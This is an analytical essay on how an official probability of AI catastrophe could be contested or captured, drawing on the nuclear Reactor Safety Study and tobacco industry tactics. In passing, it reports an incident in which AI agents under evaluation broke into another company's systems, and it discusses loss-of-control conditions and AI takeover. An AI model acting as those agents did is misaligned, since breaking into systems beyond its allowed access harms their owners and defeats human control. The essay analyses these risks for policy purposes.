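# Political contestation and capture of an official AI catastrophe risk estimate

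## What an official estimate would be and who has a stake in it

An official estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a probability, or range of probabilities, that AI will cause a catastrophe, issued by a body with a mandate from governments. "Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of mass death or worse, whether from people using AI to make weapons or from AI systems escaping human control. As of December 2026, no official estimate exists. Researchers, forecasters and survey panels have published many figures, and two international bodies assess AI risks for governments, but neither has given a probability of catastrophe.

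An official estimate attracts interest largely because of proposals to base rules on it. It would matter to states that compete over AI, companies whose value depends on AI, and campaigners who disagree about AI's main dangers. Any of them might contest the estimate, that is, openly dispute its content, method or authority, in good faith or not. A more serious possibility is capture, in which an interested party gains lasting control of the assessment, so that its output serves that party and not the public.

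### The four parts of an estimate

Estimators have to settle four things before a probability of AI catastrophe means much: which event they are forecasting, over what period, under which policies, and how wide a range they will give. A complete statement might run as follows, with invented figures:

> If governments keep their present AI laws and add no new ones, the probability that AI causes more than one million deaths between 2027 and 2036 is between 0.5% and 4%.

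Unofficial estimates of this form already exist. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause harm such as more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses between late 2025 and late 2030. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning. They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the panel's average estimate under business as usual was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%.

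That figure depends heavily on the choice of event. A loss of $100 billion is a far lower bar than human extinction, for which Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3% over the whole century. The five-year figure is about seven times the century-long one, a gap that can arise without anyone changing their mind about AI. The assumed policies also matter. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five with mitigations. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so individual experts may differ much more than it suggests. Saeri and colleagues caution that the values summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the wording of the harm scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

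Whoever writes the question therefore has as much influence over the headline as whoever answers it.

### What the official bodies have published

The broader of the two official assessments comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. In its preliminary report of July, the panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not say how likely this is. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is equally careful, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In September the panel issued a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging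 Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief does not predict severe loss of control, but the panel does not take that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

Bengio also chairs the second assessment, which began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) devotes a section to loss of control but gives no probability for it. It reports that some experts find loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and it lists the lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence. This is a respectable reason for giving no number, but anyone who would rather not see a number could also use it as an excuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell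 the difference. The UN Panel's next chance to give an estimate is its annual report, which is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to its web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

Unofficial estimates range from well under 1% to above 10%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### The risk budget

A published probability does not oblige anyone to act. It would start to bind countries if they agreed to a risk budget, a ceiling on the total probability of AI catastrophe.

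The idea has so far been worked out mainly for single organisations. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that the developer may "spend" on different capabilities. A company that wants better coding models, for instance, might assign more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) puts a similar idea into a formula. An organisation sets maximum risks for its datasets, hardware and models, adds them to get a total budget *B*, and must keep its estimated risk *R* within it:

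$$R \leq B, \qquad B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)}$$

In a treaty between countries, *R* would be the official estimate. Suppose the treaty sets a ceiling of 1% per decade and the estimators return a range of 0.4% to 3%. If the treaty uses the bottom of the range, the risk is under the ceiling and countries can carry on as they are. If it uses the midpoint, 1.7%, the risk is over the ceiling. If it uses the top, the risk has to fall by two thirds. The science is the same in all three cases, so negotiators would fight as hard over which point in the range to use as over the estimate itself.

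They would then have to decide who cuts back. One crude rule would divide the cuts by computing power. According to the UN Panel, 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China, so those two countries would bear 90% of the cuts. Other rules would divide the cuts differently, but no rule would divide them neatly, because a model trained in one country can do damage in another.

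Some proposals avoid the problem by limiting something inspectors can count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, recommends a threshold in computing power. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a workable band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, combined with a test of demonstrated capabilities. CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* argues, by analogy with nuclear power and aviation, for agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. That approach would rely most on an official estimate.

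The sums at stake could be very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what share of its yearly consumption a society should give up to avoid extinction by AI. The share is 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of extinction immediately upon an AI takeover. It is still at least 10% with the estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which are at the very bottom of the expert range. No government will spend that much on the basis of a model. But if the model is even roughly right, the lowest estimates already justify doing a lot, and the argument over the number is mostly about how much to do.

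### Who gains from which number

A group's stake in the official estimate depends on what the estimate would lead to. The account below assumes that a higher estimate would lead to tighter limits on the most capable systems.

If a high estimate led to restrictions on AI development, the United States and China would lose the most. By the UN Panel's count, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Both governments would gain from a low estimate or none. Vague wording would suit them nearly as well, because a minister can endorse a warning of "serious risks" without closing a data centre. But a leading state might welcome a high estimate if the resulting rules preserved its position or opened a rival's laboratories to inspection. The membership of existing bodies is only weak evidence of what either government wants. The published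 list of countries that nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report includes China but not the United States. The US absence is consistent with wanting no estimate, but also with several more mundane explanations.

The UN Panel observes that most other governments depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect or audit. A high and precise estimate would give them grounds to demand test results and a say in what the leaders build. It could also hurt them, because leading states might cite it when they restrict chip exports or act against open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Poorer countries value those models because they can run them at home and no foreign supplier can switch them off. Such a government would benefit most from a high figure for training at the frontier and a low one for ordinary use. It would also want to help produce the estimate.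 Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the UN Panel lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

Frontier companies, the developers of the most capable models, have the most conflicting interests. A company that is raising money wants investors to believe that its next model will transform the economy, but it wants regulators to see the same model as manageable. It can make both claims only if the official finding is vague. Companies' own documents suggest some preference for vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 28% for how well it defines its risk tolerance. The developer describes in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, such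 as "widespread economic damage", and the paper asks for probabilities and severities instead. Frontier companies could also benefit from a high estimate if it led to rules that newcomers find harder to meet.

A company may care even more about how an estimate words the event than about the percentage. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to AI companies describing the Hugging Face incident as the work of "rogue" or "autonomous" agents. They argue that investigators who adopt this language will study the model's behaviour, neglect management's decisions, and risk building the company's defence for it. On that view, a company could object less to a 5% chance of "AI escaping human control" than to a 5% chance of "developers failing to secure their systems", though both might refer to the same events.

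Start-ups and open-weight developers mostly gain from a low estimate or none. Testing and licensing rules carry fixed costs that burden small companies more, and open-weight developers, according to the UN Panel, can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after release. An estimate that assumed continued open release would attribute part of the risk to them. Smaller companies and developers could still benefit from a high estimate if the rules tied to it applied only above a computing threshold they never reach. Start-ups that sell safety testing would profit directly from a high estimate.

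People who campaign against extinction risk want a high and precise official estimate because a government's own number is harder to dismiss than an activist's. They also have the most to lose from asking for one, because opponents could cite an official 0.3% against them at every hearing, even though a risk of that order could still warrant enormous spending by the arithmetic in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Those who want a complete halt to the most advanced AI also object to a risk budget, because setting one means accepting some probability of extinction.

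Groups that work on present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and damage to users' mental health, have reason to prefer no number if "catastrophe" means extinction, because a number would draw attention and money towards events that have not happened. They could gain from a high number if the definition were broader. The list that Saeri and colleagues used includes inequality, unemployment and the centralisation of power, and the experts gave each of those risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. These groups are therefore likely to contest the definition before they contest the percentage.

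### Disagreement, bias, contestation and capture

A disputed or lopsided estimate can have several causes, only some of which involve anyone's interests, so this account of who has a stake in the number does not by itself justify an accusation.

Experts may simply disagree. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Honest forecasters who differ on those points will give very different probabilities.

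An estimate can be biased without anyone intending it. The UN Panel notes that evidence on the impacts of AI comes disproportionately from rich, English-speaking settings. Estimators who rely on that evidence may misjudge risks elsewhere.

The UN Panel's work is already contested, with or without a numerical risk estimate. Two weeks after the preliminary report came out, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, attacked its definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train the systems. He also called the attempt at neutrality a form of politics. His criticism is public and concerns the report's content, and the panel can answer it.

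Capture is a much graver charge and needs much better evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it for regulation: an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
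2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few accusations of capture meet that standard. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new federal railroad commission because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. Their best American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until its abolition, but they find that even there the industry's role is still hard to prove. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in the New Rambler Review, called the definition "exceptionally demanding".

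The standard carries over to a risk estimate fairly well. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests the intent of a statute as one measure of the public interest. The equivalent for an estimate is the mandate of the body that produces it. The UN Panel's mandate is strictly scientific, so the public interest lies in the range that the evidence best supports. Researchers could detect a shift away from that range by comparing drafts with the final text, or the official figure with independent answers to the same four-part question. To prove intent and effect, they would need letters, funding records or testimony. A low number that pleases AI companies or a high number that pleases campaigners does not meet any of these requirements by itself, since every possible number pleases someone. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who makes a similar argument that because all regulation redistributes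 income, a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the whole arrangement. By this distinction, a skewed estimate should be repaired if it still improves on guesswork and dropped if it misleads more than it informs. Carpenter and Moss accept that their high bar for diagnosing capture will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. With an AI estimate it could miss many, since much of the relevant evidence would be inside companies and closed drafting meetings.

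## Who sets the question and appoints the estimators

Whoever commissions an estimate can influence it before anyone calculates anything. The sponsor decides which harms count, picks the estimators or the people who pick them, pays for the work, and often supplies the staff who run the meetings and help with drafting. None of this requires falsifying a result. Most of it happens in private, so outsiders can seldom gather the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

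American reactor safety is an exception because Tom Murley, who worked for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), kept a notebook in 1972 and 1973 on his superiors' arguments over a study of reactor accidents. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, uses the notebook to show what each of them wanted. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors today, so this is an insider's account, though not a flattering one.

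### The accident study that the AEC withheld

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating it. In 1957 it published WASH-740, a study that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had requested while preparing a law on liability for nuclear accidents. Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and its emergency cooling and containment building then both failed. The AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and arrived at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. According to *WASH-1400*, Bartel's 2016 history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence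 to the idea that anyone could.

WASH-740 gave the public a vivid death toll with only a guess at its probability. Time magazine later judged that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. One member reasoned that newer safety systems would produce a better answer, although the AEC's head of reactor research had warned that larger reactors might produce a worse one. The warning proved correct, as the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

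The AEC then looked for a probability that would put these figures in context, and Wellock describes two attempts. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor with little operating data, concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. That would still allow two such accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. Bartel attributes this range to the contractor. The most pessimistic and most optimistic figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The AEC's regulatory staff called the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

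It had a good scientific reason for this, since the probabilities were worthless. But Bartel also lists the likely effect on public relations, a bad reason, among its motives. Someone who saw only the decision could not have told which reason mattered more.

Reactor manufacturers offered their own estimates. In a debate that began in 1969 over whether a reactor's emergency shutdown might fail, General Electric put the odds of failure at less than one in 400 trillion. AEC staff thought one in 1,000 was more reasonable, and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

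### How the AEC set the scope of the next study

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. To give it some independence, the AEC recruited an outsider, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But his appointment gave the study less independence than it seemed to. Rasmussen worked on it part time, while Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran it full time. The team of more than 50 included both contractors and AEC staff.

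Murley's notebook shows that the AEC's leaders disagreed about what Rasmussen should study. The general manager hoped that the new report would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, feared another embarrassment and wanted Rasmussen to produce convincing probabilities before studying deaths and damage. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he quipped in January 1973. The nuclear industry likewise asked why anyone should study the consequences if accidents were so unlikely. The commission at first agreed to restrict the study of consequences.

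The AEC had earlier published a death toll without a proper probability. If the restriction had held, it would then have published a probability and left out the deaths. Both publications could have been accurate about the same reactors and still given readers opposite impressions.

The AEC's position did not hold, largely because of outside pressure. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental statements, and was working on its own risk study. A lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the 1965 update, and the AEC decided it would have to release the document. Since the update's figure of 45,000 deaths was about to make headlines, a new study that included probabilities began to look useful.

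At the end of May 1973, Rasmussen told the commissioners what he expected to find. He put the chance of a core-melt accident with serious health effects at one in a million, and said the worst case, with 1,400 early deaths, would happen once in 10 billion years. Ramey then agreed to the full study. In effect, the commissioners approved the study after hearing a reassuring forecast of its results. Rasmussen had done little of the detailed analysis by then, and Wellock calls his forecast more judgement than method. In September, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

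Ramey also had the study compare reactor accidents with the everyday risks of cars, aeroplanes and lifts. The comparison remained after he left the commission and became the executive summary.

### What Rasmussen's team calculated

The team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traces what could happen next. At each safety system the tree splits into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails, and some branches end in a melted core. A fault tree supplies the probability of failure at each split. It starts from the failed system and works backwards to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could have caused the failure. It joins these causes with "and" where several must occur together, and with "or" where one is enough.

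Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency cooling fails if both its pumps fail, each with a probability of 1 in 100, or if an operator closes the wrong valve, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly probability that this sequence melts the core is

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \left( \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000} \right) = 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

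or about one in 900,000. But the pumps may not be independent. Suppose that one pump failure in ten happens because a technician has maintained both pumps wrongly. Both pumps now fail together about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, and the probability of a melted core nearly doubles. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Analysts repeat the calculation for every sequence they can think of and add up the results. The arithmetic is easy, but they need judgement to find failure rates for parts that rarely fail and to draw the trees, since the total leaves out any sequence they miss.

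The draft Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), released in August 1974, put the probability of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the one in a million that officials usually quoted. But the consequences of most accidents looked milder than many people had feared. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and much less from the dramatic pipe breaks that regulators had designed their rules around. According to Wellock, the results surprised even Rasmussen.

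The AEC sponsored the study, limited its scope and supplied many of its staff, but still did not get the probability it expected. This was largely because the method made the team work through accidents one sequence at a time, and they could not derive the failure rate of a valve from a general belief that reactors were safe.

The presentation was easier to influence. Dixy Lee Ray, by then the AEC's chairman, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. The executive summary plotted reactor risks on the same graph as those of earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and airline crashes, which made the figures look equally reliable. Critics objected that poker odds are exact and crash rates come from records of real crashes, whereas the reactor figures came from a new kind of model with very uncertain inputs.

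### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 because of its conflicting duties, so the newly created NRC published the final study in October 1975. In March 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, held hearings and told the NRC that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary, but the NRC's chairman offered a technical peer review instead. This was another decision about scope, and it left the original summary, the part that most people read, in place with the NRC's endorsement for almost two more years.

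The NRC appointed seven experts under Hal Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In September 1978, after a year's work, they strongly endorsed the use of event and fault trees in regulation. They also found that Rasmussen's study had considerably understated its uncertainty, and that the executive summary's claims went far beyond what the main report could support. Rasmussen's team had examined only two reactors, and only at full power. It had made optimistic assumptions about evacuation and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. Lewis told the commissioners early in 1979 that the uncertainties were too large for him to draw any useful conclusions about civilian reactors from the study.

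In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It said that the summary did not convey the full consequences of accidents or how uncertain their probabilities were, that the original peer review had been inadequate, and that nobody should use the study's absolute figures uncritically. The commissioners also said that the study contained important insights, but this received less attention. The Washington Post reported in its headline that the NRC had called the study "unreliable".

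About ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps failed, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments let the cooling water drain away. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, among the most important. The team had also warned about the danger of a plant losing all its electrical power, but the NRC did not issue a rule on that until 1988.

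Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's review group and later directed the NRC's research, told an NRC audience in 2015 that the estimated frequencies were "more or less right". A rough check suggests that the estimate of one core melt per 17,000 reactor-years was about four times too low. About 400 power reactors running for about 50 years makes 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies roughly one core melt. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

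This test is unfair in some ways. Rasmussen's team did not study Soviet reactors, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they were not independent. But external shocks that disable several systems at once are close to what Lewis's group said the study had handled badly. The old figure of one in a million would be much further off, at about 250 times too low.

In a short history for students, the NRC traces the study's troubles to the AEC's role as a promoter of nuclear power. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence for capture is mixed. Murley's notebook documents the intent, and the executive summary was slanted the way Ramey wanted. But the main estimate moved against the sponsor's wishes, and the sponsor was a government agency, though its worries closely resembled the industry's. The clearest damage was to the study's credibility. When the NRC disowned the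 slanted summary, it also discredited sound analysis that might have helped at Three Mile Island.

### What the UN Panel may study

The UN General Assembly tried to keep assessment and policy apart. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 gives the UN Panel a scientific mandate and leaves policy to a separate meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In a July 2026 press briefing transcribed by the UN, Bengio said that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence, and that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work.

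Deciding the scope of that work was still political. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, which covers the resolution's adoption, records that developing countries emphasised inclusion and help with building their own AI capacity, while the European Union emphasised scientific independence. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". A government can make the Panel less likely to estimate the probability of catastrophe by giving it other work, without opposing such an estimate.

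The resolution confines the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to "the non-military domain", which is the most important limit on its scope. The Panel's July 2026 report therefore leaves out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons. The Panel takes the exclusion to cover the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies too, insofar as this concerns the military.

An official estimate from the Panel would therefore cover only part of the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over a decade is 3%, and that a third of this comes from military systems. The Panel could correctly report 2%, which would meet a treaty ceiling of 2.5% even though the total risk exceeded it. States would also have a motive to classify dangerous work as military. If an army took over development of a risky biological model from a civilian laboratory,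 the official figure might fall while the danger stayed the same.

The Panel's mandate is also to synthesise and analyse existing research, which clearly allows it to report other people's probabilities of catastrophe. If it polled its own 40 members or built its own event trees, an opponent could object that this was new research beyond its mandate. The resolution does not obviously settle the point. Governments could settle it by asking for an estimate, because the Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

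### Who chose the UN Panel and who pays for it

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel's 40 places. According to the Associated Press, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended a list, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members serve until February 2029.

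The United States objected mainly to the Panel's existence. Its representative called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. The list included two Americans, the same number as from China, but her complaint has some force, because knowing that three agencies reviewed 2,600 people does not explain why they preferred these 40.

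The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's representative alleged that this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and so might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine supported the Panel itself, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so no country could vote for 39 members and against one.

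Britain voted for the list and urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. In June Bengio described some of the arrangements to the Assembly (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members had chosen among seven working groups according to their expertise. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say in decisions, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions.

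The Panel gets its money from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. Its donors include no AI company and neither of the two countries that lead in AI. This protects the Panel from the most obvious conflicts of interest but leaves it dependent on voluntary contributions. At the June meeting, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for gatherings like the one in Madrid where members had planned their first report.

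Donors could prevent an official estimate by underfunding it, without ever commenting on it. The AEC first planned to do the Reactor Safety Study with a few staff and about $200,000, and its overworked regulators made no progress. The study ended up employing nearly 60 experts and costing several million dollars. According to co-chair Maria Ressa, the UN Panel's members wrote their report in about a month and a half. That was enough time to summarise the literature, but not to analyse each sequence of events by which AI might cause a catastrophe.

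The secretariat could also be a channel of influence. The UN digital office coordinates it and handles fundraising, and its staff include people from the telecommunication union and UNESCO. These three bodies also reviewed the candidates, so they support the people they helped to choose. Nothing on record suggests that they have steered the findings, and the rules are meant to prevent it. Members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on substance, although they belong administratively to the UN University. The Panel had full discretion over the content of its report, which no UN body or government had to approve.

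Compared with Rasmussen, then, the Panel's members have much more control over their text and far fewer resources for producing a number.

### How the UN Panel writes about catastrophe

The Panel does not need outside approval for its reports, but its members still have to agree with each other. The July report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly in June that "consensus has a cost", because 40 scientists who must agree move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence. She called the result the floor of the members' concern, not the ceiling. She also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. If she is right, the report's caution on catastrophe comes more from how the members reach agreement than from government pressure.

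That would help to explain why the report warns of catastrophic outcomes without giving a probability. For example, it says that AI is steadily lowering the expertise non-state groups need for biological attacks, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. At the July briefing Bengio preferred to talk about several plausible futures, from an early plateau in AI capabilities to rapid self-improvement, and said that governments should choose policies that would work in any of them. This is sensible advice for someone who cannot rank the futures by likelihood, but it is less useful to someone with a limited budget, who has to know whether a future has a 1% or a 30% chance of happening.

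In its chapter on the economy, the Panel reports a large survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, whose median expectation was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030. It cites no comparable forecast for catastrophe, though forecasters have produced some. One defence of this difference is that economists will be able to check a productivity forecast in a few years, whereas a forecast of catastrophe may never get a useful test. The Panel does not explain the difference in its report.

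Its September brief, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is closer in structure to a risk calculation. In it, Bengio names three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. In a fault tree, these would be three causes joined by "and". An analyst would next estimate how often each occurs, and how often they occur together because of a shared cause, such as a flawed training method. The brief finds that all three were present in the Hugging Face incident, but does not give a forecast.

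The brief's definition would matter a great deal if the Panel ever took that next step. It counts control as lost whenever people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, even if nobody dies. The probability of loss of control in this sense would be much higher than the probability of mass death, and newspapers could easily confuse the two.

### The chair's power in the International AI Safety Report

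The International AI Safety Report settles disagreements differently, by letting its chair, Bengio, decide what goes in. Advisers nominated by governments comment on the drafts, as do outside reviewers, who for the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Neither the companies nor the governments have a veto, so a dissatisfied government can do little except withhold its support, as the United States did in 2026.

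A chair with the final say could publish a probability over the objections of several advisers, which would be difficult in a panel that works by consensus. But opponents could more easily attack that figure as one man's opinion, and could point out that Bengio takes part in policy debates in his own right, as he acknowledged at the July briefing. A figure that 40 experts from every region had agreed on would be harder to dismiss this way, though they might agree only on a range too wide to be very useful.

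Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent. If both published similar probabilities, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between groups with separate leaders.

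## How tobacco and oil companies weakened official findings of risk

The Atomic Energy Commission sponsored the accident study it was worried about, so it could limit what Rasmussen examined. Cigarette makers and oil companies had no such control over official research on smoking and global warming, so they used manufactured doubt, which is research and publicity funded to make a risk finding look less settled than it is.

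The tobacco companies used a wider range of tactics than the oil companies. They funded research, published it selectively, recruited experts, attacked official studies and finally went to court. Lawsuits against the companies later forced them to release millions of internal documents, so historians can compare what executives planned with what they told the public.

### Funding the research

In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". A year later researchers announced that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed in December 1953 to fight science with science, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018). *Activity of the Tobacco Industry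 in Research and Scientific Literature*, a review of the industry's methods, reports that John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded them that supporting research was better than shunning it.

In January 1954 tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in newspapers across the United States. They said there was no proof that smoking caused cancer, promised to help find out whether it did, and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to pay for the work. C. C. Little, a respected geneticist, was its scientific head. The industry also promised that year to make all its findings public, but broke that promise, according to Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on tobacco control. The committee sent a pamphlet of favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

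An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts that the public already had in mind. By this reasoning, the companies only had to keep open the question of whether cigarettes were safe, rather than prove that they were. Smokers and legislators would probably put off a decision for as long as experts seemed to disagree.

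Much of the research that the industry funded was sound. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who had strong evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was useful to cigarette makers because it gave them another cause of lung cancer to talk about. Weatherall and colleagues call this "industrial selection", in which a company finds scientists whose honest methods or topics already suit it and pays them to do more of the same. In another of their examples, drug companies funded studies of whether a class of heart drugs calmed irregular heartbeats. The drugs did, but later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing people.

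Some grants had no visible connection with smoking. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports that Philip Morris promised the biologist Sydney Brenner's new institute $15 million a year for 15 years to do basic research. Critics thought that even this money helped the industry sow doubt. That is harder to establish than the Hueper case, because basic biology does not obviously favour anyone. Still, a company that pays for a lot of good science is presumably taken more seriously on other scientific questions.

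### Publishing selectively

The tobacco industry also kept some of its own research quiet. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (2004) summarised evidence that Philip Morris had used a laboratory in Germany to study the dangers of passive smoking and had apparently never published the results. According to a chapter by the European Environment Agency, lawyers and executives, not scientists, controlled how the industry designed, conducted and released its research.

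The results that the tobacco industry did release could mislead because of how they were presented. R.J. Reynolds was heavily involved in the 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to smoke at work and at home. The researchers combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* presents the data for the two groups separately and shows substantial exposure in workplaces that allowed smoking.

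A company can also weaken a finding of risk without hiding or distorting anything, by choosing which of independent scientists' published results to share. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing.

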